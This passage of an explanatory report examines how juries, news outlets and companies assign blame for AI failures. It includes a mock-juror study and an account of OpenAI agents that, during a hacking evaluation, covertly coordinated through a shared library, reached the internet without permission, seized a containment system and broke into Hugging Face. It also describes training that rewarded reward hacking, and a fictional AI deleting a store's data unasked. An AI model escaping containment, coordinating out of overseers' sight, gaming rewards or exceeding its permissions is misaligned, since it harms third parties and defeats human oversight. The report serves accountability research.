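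Part of the difficulty is that opinion of a brand measures blame only indirectly. Srinivasan and Abi's scale rates a brand from bad to good, low to high quality, and harmful to beneficial. A mother who reads about the overdose might give the pharmacy a low rating because its chatbot is dangerous, even if she thinks nobody could have prevented the error. Purchase intent is an even less direct measure. She may blame the pharmacy but keep shopping there because it is the only one in town, or stop shopping there as a precaution without blaming anyone.

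People usually rate the company that deployed the AI. Srinivasan and Abi acknowledge that they didn't separate blame for the algorithm, its designer and the company that chose to use it. If customers forgave the pharmacy after it blamed the AI, they might have excused everyone or moved their anger to the developer. The pharmacy's rating would look the same in either case.

These measures can show whether an explanation benefits the company. A company that keeps more customers by blaming an algorithm has a reason to do so even if the public holds the company just as responsible. Srinivasan and Abi accordingly advise managers that, after an error, they can highlight the algorithm's role and its lack of agency, unless the algorithm seems too human.

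## A mock-juror experiment: where the AI's share of fault goes

An American jury in an accident case often has to state each party's fault as a percentage, which the judge uses to work out who pays what. An AI system can't be assigned a share because it isn't a legal person and has no money. A juror who thinks a chatbot was 15% to blame has to give those 15 points to somebody else, and the verdict won't show that she blamed the chatbot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made this reassignment visible by asking people to divide the fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it.

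### Four invented lawsuits

The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 199 Americans online. Each participant judged two of four stories, which produced 398 sets of answers. In every story, someone loses $100,000 by accident and sues both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

- Fake kidnapping: A fan clones an influencer's voice, once with an AI tool and several times with ordinary software, and shares the recordings. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays a ransom. Nobody knows whether it was the AI's recording.
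- Weight-loss plan: A man with a kidney condition ignores the warning on an AI diet plan that a friend has passed on. He also takes the friend's advice to fast every week, and the fasting damages his kidneys. The diet itself was safe.
- Leaked manuscript: A novelist emails his unpublished book to an editor friend, who uploads it to a chatbot for feedback. The company trains its AI on uploads unless users opt out. Other users extract long passages and post them, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
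- Data loss: A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server that he shares with an electronics store. To free up space, the AI deletes order and delivery data more than a week old without asking anyone. Most of the deleted data belongs to the store.

Participants first had to pass a test on what counts as legal fault. A party is at fault only if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without its conduct, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Participants then answered yes-or-no questions, based on the path model of blame, about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. Finally, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

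In the second phase, the mock jurors learned that an AI can't bear legal fault and divided 100% of the fault among the other three parties. In the third, they learned some rules for turning percentages into money and divided the fault again. They could see their earlier answers each time, so few of the changes should be due to forgetting.

The yes-or-no answers predicted fairly well which party would get more blame. When the answers gave more reasons to blame one party than another (for example, both a duty and an ability to prevent the harm rather than just one), that party got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons in the second phase. The amounts were much less predictable. Two parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

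### Who blamed the AI

Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI far more often for the leaked manuscript (40% of answers) and the data loss (37%) than for the kidnapping (16%) or the diet (10%). Nguyen and colleagues had the deployer help cause the harm only in the manuscript and data-loss stories. But those are also the only two in which the AI's own output clearly did damage, so participants may have been reacting to what the AI did, what the deployer did, or both.

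One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had acted "without checking with anyone first," and saw no reason to blame the company separately, which wasn't directly involved in the deletion. Critics of the word "rogue" worry about this reasoning. Another participant gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to."

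The share of fault participants gave the AI was at most weakly related to how much of a mind they saw in AI. At the end, they rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pain or pleasure (experience). The AI's share of the fault had a correlation of 0.12 with perceived agency (95% interval from −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 with perceived experience (from −0.04 to 0.26). However, the questions were about products such as ChatGPT, not the AI in the stories, and two-thirds of participants answered zero to both questions about feelings. A person who sees no mind in ChatGPT could still see one in an agent that deletes a shop's records on its own initiative.

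### Two measures of "blame leakage"

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that shifts from the AI to the victim or the user when mock jurors can no longer assign fault to the AI. The amount of leakage depends on where the AI's share should have gone, and the researchers give two answers to that question.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take all of it. Any net gain by the victim and the user is then a leak:

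absolute leakage = rise in the victim's share + rise in the user's share

The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties should keep the same ratios as before. Each one's benchmark is its old share, scaled up to fill the gap:

benchmark = first-phase share × 100 ÷ (100 − AI's share)

proportional leakage = deployer's benchmark − deployer's second-phase share

Three participants happened to give identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first phase: victim 10%, deployer 40%, user 35% and AI 15%. The deployer's benchmark is 40 × 100 ÷ 85, or about 47%. In the second phase the three went different ways:

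| Victim / deployer / user | Absolute leakage (points) | Proportional leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | 0 | −8 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | 25 | 17 |

The first participant moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. The second divided them proportionally among the others, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility." The third cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30%, even though there was now one fewer party to blame.

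In the study, 97 answers gave the AI some fault. By the absolute measure, the deployer took on less than the AI's full share in 71 of them (73%). Of those 71, the victim alone gained fault in 23, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. By the proportional measure, which leaves out two answers that had given the AI 100%, the deployer fell below its benchmark in only 26 of 95 (27%). Neither count includes differences smaller than one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever is larger.

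### Why the baseline matters so much

The two figures are far apart because the absolute measure also counts people who only scaled up their earlier answers. For the second participant, that scaling alone sends 8 of the 15 points to the victim and the user. The smaller the deployer's original share, the more of the AI's share goes to others, and if the deployer started at zero, all of it does. About a quarter of the 97 answers come from the kidnapping and diet stories, in which the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who did not assign the AI's share to the deployer in those stories may simply have read them carefully.

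Courts have precedents for both baselines. The absolute baseline is right if an AI is like an employee, because an employer normally answers for an employee's entire share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares to get 64%. The proportional baseline fits better if the AI is more like an unrelated party that can't pay, since courts usually divide that party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. In a California case, two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% of the bill.

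The 73% figure therefore shows how often jurors departed from a rule they had never been told, that a company should answer for its AI. It is not the share of jurors who let the company off. The 27% is better evidence of people moving fault away from the deployer, though some of them may simply have reconsidered the case.

When fault did shift elsewhere, it went to the user slightly more often than to the victim. This is consistent with Elish's "moral crumple zone" and with earlier experiments on Americans eligible for jury service, reported in Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022). About 30 people read sixteen reports of crashes in which a self-driving system had told the human to take over, sometimes only moments earlier. On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), their average rating was 12.5. When Avery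 replaced "the AI" with "the developers of the AI" for another group, the average was still 12.5, and with "the company that created the AI" it rose only to 15.4.

Those groups were small, and the scale forced people to blame one party less if they blamed the other more. A second experiment, with 130 people, made a more useful comparison between a judge who set an unjustifiably high bail on an AI's advice and one who did so on a human expert's advice. On a similar scale, where 50 meant equal fault, the average was 38 with the AI and 47 with the human expert, so people put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI.

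### From percentages to money

What a leak costs depends on two sets of rules. One set deals with the victim's own fault. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Under comparative fault, the victim's percentage only reduces the payment, but most states also have a cutoff. The law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), in its June 2026 update, lists four states and the District of Columbia with contributory negligence and ten states with no general cutoff. Ten more bar victims who are at least 50% at fault, and 25 bar those who are more than 50% at fault. (South Dakota has a rule of its own.)

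The other set determines what happens when one defendant can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the victim bears the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable sum from any at-fault defendant. The same firm's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), also updated in June 2026, lists 14 states with several liability and seven with joint and several liability. The other 29 use compromises, often making a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of fault is above a certain percentage.

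Applied to the three participants' answers, these rules produce very different payments. Suppose the editor has no money, so the novelist can collect only from the AI company, and the state deducts the novelist's own share from his $100,000 loss:

| Victim / deployer / user | Several liability | Joint and several from 51% | Joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
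| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under the middle rule, the first two answers differ by $43,000, although both participants originally gave the company 40% of the fault. In a state with contributory negligence, the novelist would get nothing in any of the three cases.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls such cutoffs a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). A plaintiff who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing, while one at 49.9% may recover a large sum. Jurors who know about the cutoff might adjust their percentages to avoid that result. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they do in the third phase by teaching some participants a rule with a cutoff and others only rules without one. An on-screen calculator showed the dollar amount each answer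 would produce.

After people learned about a cutoff, only 10 of their 258 answers moved across it, nine of them in the victim's favor. In the comparison group, where people didn't know about the cutoff, 3 of 131 answers crossed it. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Pooled, they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the cutoff by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval from 0.3 to 7.6).

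People who did cross the threshold rarely admitted why. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had led the editor to believe his upload would be safe, a detail that wasn't in the story. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. Such a rule would protect victims when fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. The evidence that jurors wouldn't be tempted is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the effect of the version with a 51% threshold could be anything from a 1-point fall to a 15-point rise.

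### What this means for "rogue"

All participants read the same neutral account of each case, so the experiment can't show how "rogue" or "glitch" would have affected their answers. The data-loss AI comes close to what reporters call rogue, since it made its own assumption about which files mattered and deleted files without permission. Even so, participants assigned it no fault in 63% of their answers about it.

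Suppose the word "rogue" did persuade a juror to blame the machine. Without it, she would have assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 50% to the deployer and 40% to the user. After reading it, she assigns 20% to the AI. If she takes those points from everyone in proportion, the victim gets 8%, the deployer 40%, the user 32% and the AI 20%. Removing the AI and scaling the other shares up to 100% restores the original 10, 50 and 40, so the victim loses nothing to the label. But if she takes all 20 points from the deployer, the shares are 10, 30, 40 and 20, which scale up to 12.5, 37.5 and 50 without the AI. The deployer's share has fallen by a quarter, yet the proportional measure would show no leakage, because it starts from percentages that the label had already changed.

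No group in the study divided the fault among three parties from the start, so the results don't distinguish between these two jurors. Merely listing the AI as a possible culprit may also have encouraged people to blame it. A real jury wouldn't see the AI on the form, and a company's lawyers may not be allowed to blame it. California, for instance, bars the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, although the same section still allows evidence of other people's comparative fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

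Other features of the design limit how far the percentages apply to real trials. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they never deliberated. In a real jury room, one juror who insists that software can't be guilty might persuade the other eleven. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote the stories so that the fault would fall near the legal cutoffs, so they gave every victim some part in the harm, whereas the toddler in the pharmacy case had none. The user in the stories was never the victim, but people who follow a chatbot's bad advice are often both, so any fault shifted to the user would reduce their own compensation.

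The experiment's biggest gap on developer blame is that one company both develops and deploys the AI. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two corporations can settle the division of blame by contract. A contract may settle who pays, but jurors in the pharmacy case would still have to decide whether the AI company or the pharmacy was more at fault. Colorado's legislature has set rules for that question in discrimination cases, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. If the family sued only the pharmacy, the jury might not be able to assign any fault to the developer, since Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* notes that some states forbid assigning fault to third parties.

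Researchers could use these lawsuits to test the effect of the word "rogue." They would ask mock jurors to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and a separate developer, without listing the AI as an option.

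## Studies of news coverage: whether reports name the system or the firm

The second step in the critics' argument is that words like "glitch" and "rogue" hide a firm's choices from readers. Researchers can test this without jurors or volunteers by counting what news reports mention, but few have done so for AI failures. The closest study covers 56 stories about one chatbot in 2016, and most of the larger studies count something slightly different, such as humanlike verbs or calls for regulation.

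### How researchers count responsibility

In a content analysis, researchers pick a set of articles, write questions with fixed answers, and train people called coders to answer them for each article. For reports on the pharmacy's chatbot, one question might be who or what caused the wrong dose, and another might be who should fix the problem. The questions are separate because a reporter can describe the chatbot as the cause and still expect the AI company to fix the problem.

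Coders sometimes disagree, so researchers check how far their agreement exceeds chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two coders disagree about 10 of 100 headlines, and would have disagreed about 50 by chance, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1. A high alpha shows that the coders understood the questions in the same way, but the questions may still be the wrong ones.

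Media researchers often use the political scientist Shanto Iyengar's distinction between episodic reports, which describe a single event and the people in it, and thematic reports, which describe the wider conditions behind such events. In his experiments, television viewers more often held poor people responsible for poverty after episodic reports and society responsible after thematic ones. Pedal Love's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, applies the distinction to road deaths. It classifies the headline "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side" as episodic, and as non-agentive because it doesn't mention a driver. A thematic report would include information about the road or the traffic system.

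A thematic report doesn't necessarily name a firm. An article on the dangers of medical chatbots is thematic even if it blames only "technology." The headline "AI company released chatbot it knew could ignore safety instructions" is episodic but blames the developer.

### Who gets the blame in print

Twitter users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist messages soon after its launch in March 2016. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examined 56 stories about the incident from 13 Spanish- and English-language outlets, including El País, The Guardian and Wired. The study's three coders agreed closely (alpha 0.91). Forty percent of the stories identified Twitter users as responsible, and 17% identified Microsoft. A third of the stories attributed Tay's failure to an organized attack by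 users, 18% to the interaction between people and the software, and 14% to a fault in its code.

Most of these stories, then, blamed users rather than Microsoft, a glitch or a rogue machine. A third of the stories presented Tay as a victim, in some cases as a "baby robot," while only 12% did the same for the groups it had insulted.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the media adopted Microsoft's account, in which a company vice president blamed a "coordinated attack." The counts alone can't establish this, because users really did provoke Tay and reporters could see the tweets for themselves. The 21% of stories that repeated ideas from a conference speech by Microsoft's chief executive are better evidence of borrowing. The sample is also small (17% is nine or ten stories), and the stated period, April to November 2016, begins after the launch, so it may leave out the first week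 of coverage. The researchers write of Tay's "malfunctioning" while arguing that only Microsoft should have to account for it, so the word evidently doesn't stop a writer from blaming the firm.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analyzed 71 articles in English and French from September 2025 to January 2026. The articles covered 36 cases in which someone had a psychiatric crisis, or died by suicide, after using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles in which coders could identify a cause, 45 (74%) attributed the harm to the AI system's behavior. Even so, 51 of 60 articles (85%) included calls for regulation, and Chung and colleagues describe corporate accountability as a frequent theme.

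The study's category of "AI system behavior" doesn't separate "ChatGPT encouraged him" from "OpenAI released a chatbot that encouraged him," so the share of articles that named a firm as the cause is unknown. Two coders read every article and settled their disagreements by discussion, which doesn't show how often they disagreed at first. The percentages are based on articles, so a well-known case counts once for each article about it. Some of the reporting may also have blamed the systems too much, since more than half of the articles relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one cited police or medical records.

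The largest study of responsibility claims, *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021), is older and more general. Brantner and Saurwein drew a random sample of Austrian news items that mentioned automation, robots, algorithms or AI, and coded the 1,176 relevant ones, published between 1991 and 2018. Agreement between coders (alpha) was at least 0.85 for every question. A claim that somebody was responsible for a problem or its solution appeared in 13.7% of the items, although the share reached a quarter in 2018. Of the 296 claims, 44.6% concerned industry, 23.3% politics and 6.8% individuals such as users.

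Industry's large share is weaker evidence against the critics than it seems, because half of those claims came from people in industry. The coders also counted a manufacturer's promise to build safer robots together with an accusation that it had built a dangerous one. Their list of responsible parties contained only people and institutions, so the results left out sentences that blamed the algorithm itself. The critics' best support is that 68% of the articles that mentioned a risk held nobody responsible for it, though many of those risks were general ones, such as job losses, with no single culprit.

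*Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal placed responsibility for creating and solving ethical problems with generative AI on society more often than on individuals. That comparison doesn't show how often the newspapers named a particular company.

Crashes of automated vehicles would suit this research because the driver, the software and the manufacturer could each be blamed. King (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gathered local news about 202 fatal Tesla crashes, 155 of them in the United States. She used software to find frequent words and topics, so her main results are findings such as "fire" appearing in 30% of cases. She didn't count how often reporters blamed Tesla or the driver.

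In a study of 229 newspaper articles about ordinary crashes from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, von Schneidemesser, Bettge and colleagues found that the passive voice and metonymy shift responsibility away from drivers. Metonymy means using the name of one thing for something connected with it, as when "a car hit a cyclist" stands for what the driver did. Readers know that somebody was driving. If the car drove itself, the sentence is literally true, and readers are less used to connecting a car with its engineers than with its driver.

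Even a perfect count of what outlets printed doesn't measure what readers conclude. Twitter users might be blamed in 40% of stories but by a different share of readers. Some people read only the headline, some already have a firm opinion of Microsoft, and some will think of the company unprompted, as the students in Petersen and Almor's experiment did. Coders also read differently from most people, because their job is to search each article for a culprit. A count also can't show whether a reporter left something out or never knew it. For example, a story written on the day of a failure can't include test results that emerge months later.

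### Scoring humanlike language by computer

Coding by hand is slow, so some researchers use software to measure how humanlike the language about AI is. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduced the best-known method. The software removes the word for the AI from a sentence and asks a language model which pronouns would fit the gap:

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

For the sentence "The chatbot defied the pharmacy's orders," the language model might give "he" and "she" a combined probability of 60% and "it" 20% (invented figures). The ratio would then be 3 and the score would be above zero, which counts as humanlike. In "The pharmacy installed the chatbot," "it" would be much more likely, so the score would be negative. Headlines from about 14,000 news articles scored much higher than the abstracts of the research papers that the articles cited.

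*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) counts texts that have at least one sentence describing AI in humanlike terms. Such counts depend heavily on text length. If 5% of all sentences were humanlike, a six-sentence abstract would have a 26% chance of containing one, and a 30-sentence article would have a 79% chance. Length might partly explain why Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, found some humanlike description of AI in 88% of news articles and 74% of research abstracts.

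Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, started with 18,032 articles that 15 outlets on three continents published between 2022 and 2024, and identified 1,631 that were mainly about language models. Of these, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% met a narrower definition by crediting it with mental activity, as "thinks" does. The reliability of the coding (alpha) was 0.76 for the first judgment and 0.78 for the second. Some of the humanlike language was hostile, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters," so not all of it can favor the companies.

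None of these scores measures whether a report names the firm. "OpenAI's chatbot defied its orders" uses very humanlike language and names the firm, while "A glitch led to a wrong dose" uses no humanlike language and names nobody.

### The apology that xAI never made

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated a sexualized image of two young girls at a user's request. Several days into the resulting scandal, major outlets reported that the company was taking action. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts that xAI had announced no such action. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies."

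Reuters also used text from a Grok post on X in its story and headline. The post expressed deep regret and stated that xAI was reviewing the failure, but a user had prompted Grok to write a "heartfelt apology." Reuters later amended the story and headline, after other outlets had adapted the report. Grok couldn't have investigated how the image came about, so the post contained no news about xAI's plans.

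Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls." A researcher coding it would record the chatbot as both the cause and the party making amends. CNBC's version, "Musk's Grok AI bot is fixing safeguard 'lapses,'" also presents the chatbot as making the repair. The Guardian's subheading, "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards," is the only one of the three to make the company the subject, but it credited xAI with a statement and a repair effort that the company had never announced. A study that counted mentions of the firm would still rate it best.

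The writer Parker Molloy, who collected these headlines, called such framing a gift to companies that would rather not answer for their products. In *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, she similarly argues that reporters in early 2023 wrote about the "feelings" of the Bing chatbot known as Sydney when they should have asked why Microsoft had released it without proper testing. In the Grok case, the misleading verb also left readers with the false belief that somebody had accepted responsibility.

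Ball thinks the journalists saw the official statement they expected to see. Genuine company statements are rare in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms. Its editors had tagged 3.4% of reports as responses from developers or deployers, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that 97% of the tagged reports were mislabeled. Many recorded reactions from victims, legislators and other outsiders instead. A reporter who can't get the company's side of a story may be tempted to quote the chatbot.

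The case also shows that counting headlines can mislead, because several outlets took the same claim from one news agency. A researcher who treated their reports as independent would mistake one error for a pattern.

### "Going rogue" in reports about OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the conduct of its AI agents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of OpenAI's internal culture. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), an article on the local news site SFist, quotes these remarks but opens by describing the suit as being about AI models "going rogue and acting without 'proper safeguards' in place."

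Bonta had said that people shouldn't build or test dangerous things without "proper safeguards." In Barmann's sentence, the models lack safeguards. But the headline refers to OpenAI's lack of oversight, so a coder who read only headlines would classify the article differently from one who read the first sentence.

The subheading of ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) names OpenAI as the party that allegedly "endangered the public," while the subheading of The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), a roundup of commentary on the July break-in, refers to technology with "a mind of its own." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), a column by Anika Collier Navaroli, calls the same event "OpenAI's hack."

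| Source | Wording | Who acts | OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | OpenAI allegedly "endangered the public" | OpenAI | Actor |
| Barmann | "its AI models going rogue" | The models | Owner and defendant |
| The Week | "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own" | The technology | Maker |
| Columbia Journalism Review | "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face" | OpenAI | Actor |

All four wordings refer to OpenAI, so counting mentions of the firm would miss the difference between them. The last puts the most blame on the company, but a reader could take it to mean that OpenAI decided to hack Hugging Face, which California does not allege.

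The blame can also differ between a headline and its article. Below its headline, The Week quotes a TechCrunch journalist who blamed the break-in on OpenAI's "very human mistake" of using an insufficiently secure test environment.

A report that replaces "rogue" can still fail to identify the firm's decisions. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) links to an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whose web address contains the words "rogue AI didn't breach Hugging Face, human decisions did." That wording corrects the label but doesn't specify whose decisions they were. The headline of Ahmed's (2026) Fortune column, *‘Going rogue’*, asks whether to stop talking about "faulty" models as if they were people, but "faulty" itself frames the problem as a glitch.

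Rogue framing can also be used to blame the developer, as the rival hypothesis about "rogue" suggests. According to Barmann, the complaint accuses OpenAI of having "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times in tests. The complaint still presents the agents as beyond control, but it uses their independence as evidence against OpenAI.

### Advice to reporters, and its limits

In September 2026 the Associated Press, whose style rules many newsrooms follow, warned journalists that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." It asked them to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect. The Columbia Journalism Review column quotes this guidance and adds that reporters make the problem worse when they repeat the companies' humanlike language. Navaroli recommends consulting experts, including some who dispute that models can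 go rogue.

Navaroli gives the example of a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the child knew from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment." The example works better as a criticism of the hotel's password than of dramatic language about AI. It makes such language sound silly, but it also likens the AI to a person, and Navaroli credits the child with "a ton of motivation."

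The advice to name a system's developer is useful, but reporters can follow it without explaining what the developer did. For example, "OpenAI's model went rogue" names the developer but doesn't describe any design decisions. The advice could also lead reporters to overlook the business using the system, such as a pharmacy.

Avoiding humanlike language altogether is hard. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she describes models as "trained" and avoids saying that they "learn." She still has to search her drafts for every use of "AI" as a noun. Higgins, who objects strongly to "rogue," himself writes that OpenAI's agents had "unexpectedly accessed" Hugging Face.

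His verb, "accessed," is defensible because the agents did access Hugging Face and no employee typed the commands. Making something the subject of a sentence, as in "the boiler exploded," doesn't make it morally responsible. The Associated Press's warning covers verbs of thought and feeling, which were much rarer than agentive wording in general in the articles Nguyen and Wischnewski studied. A reporter can keep "accessed" and still include the firm's part, for example by writing that the agents accessed Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran in an insecure environment.

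## What companies said after real incidents, and what the record showed

The break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, is one of the few cases that allow a close comparison between a company's wording and its decisions. OpenAI gave its first explanation on 21 July 2026. Five weeks later it published a timeline of what its staff had seen and done since May.

### OpenAI's first account

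Several of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack. Sam Altman wrote on X that "we had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," as Common Dreams reported. In a fuller statement, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident." It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal."

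Altman's "we" refers to the company, but to "have" an incident sounds like having an accident. "Hyperfocused" is a mild form of rogue framing because it suggests the models tried too hard to do something OpenAI had asked for.

The statement did disclose that OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses in released products, because it wanted to find out the most the models could do. But it didn't mention any earlier warnings. It credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity "internally," which was true of an alert on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble since May.

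### What staff knew before the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, and let them install programs from an internal software library. In May, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another in this library. OpenAI calls the result a message board. Some agents also used the library to reach the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

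| Date (2026) | What happened or came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents getting onto the internet without permission | Training continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
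| 5–6 July | After the library crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | Took the library offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and informed Hugging Face |
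| 23–29 July | Investigators found one more copy of a related model still running | Shut down the model family by 23 July and the last copy on 29 July |

The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the more serious alert eight days later. This breakdown in communication resembles Nissenbaum's "many hands" barrier, except that OpenAI could have set up a procedure for passing such warnings on.

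In hindsight, the restart on 7 July looks like the worst decision. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents got out the next day through one it hadn't found. It couldn't have patched an unknown flaw, but it had good reason to suspect that the agents would find one, because they had just taken over a system it relied on to contain them.

Whether this was careless or reckless depends on what people at OpenAI foresaw. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy analysis, mentions media reports that OpenAI was warned its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. If those reports are right, somebody foresaw the general danger, but they don't establish that anyone expected an attack on another company that week.

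OpenAI judged its response slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The wording in the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is "should have triggered an earlier response," which, unlike "could have," is an admission of fault.

The post also describes a missing safeguard that is harder to excuse than the others. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads its models' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous plans, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A company has to switch off the filters that block hacking to measure hacking ability, but it can keep the monitoring on, because alerting staff wouldn't lower the models' scores.

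### Where the "hyperfocus" came from

Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to the technical report, OpenAI had trained this model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work." So OpenAI had partly aimed for the trait that the July statement presented as an explanation.

When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it also found that it had rewarded some of the behavior it later called misaligned. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and got a high reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often. Similarly, the developer of the invented stocking agent rewarded completed orders without checking the supplier.

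The choice of test contributed too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and some of them may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI gave these tasks to agents it had trained not to give up, and let some of the agents work far longer than its products allow.

These findings support the first step in the critics' argument, that the firm's choices contributed to the harm. They are limited because OpenAI did the analysis itself and published only parts of the data. But they also go against OpenAI's own interest, which makes them more believable than findings that cleared the company would be.

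### Two readings of "rogue"

In July and August OpenAI's documents used "misaligned" for the models' actions, while "rogue" came mostly from other people. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) referred to "the rogue AI incident." One headline in the AI Incident Database begins "OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm." People calling for an inquiry also used the word. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to investigate "systemic failures," which does not excuse the company.

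The most detailed objection comes from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model's outputs reflect processes and decisions made by people, not any intent of its own. They recommend that investigators start with what managers decided, because starting with why the model misbehaved leads them to treat the event as new and mysterious, which is how the company would like to present it. In a longer report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they call such events "AI model hazards," meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

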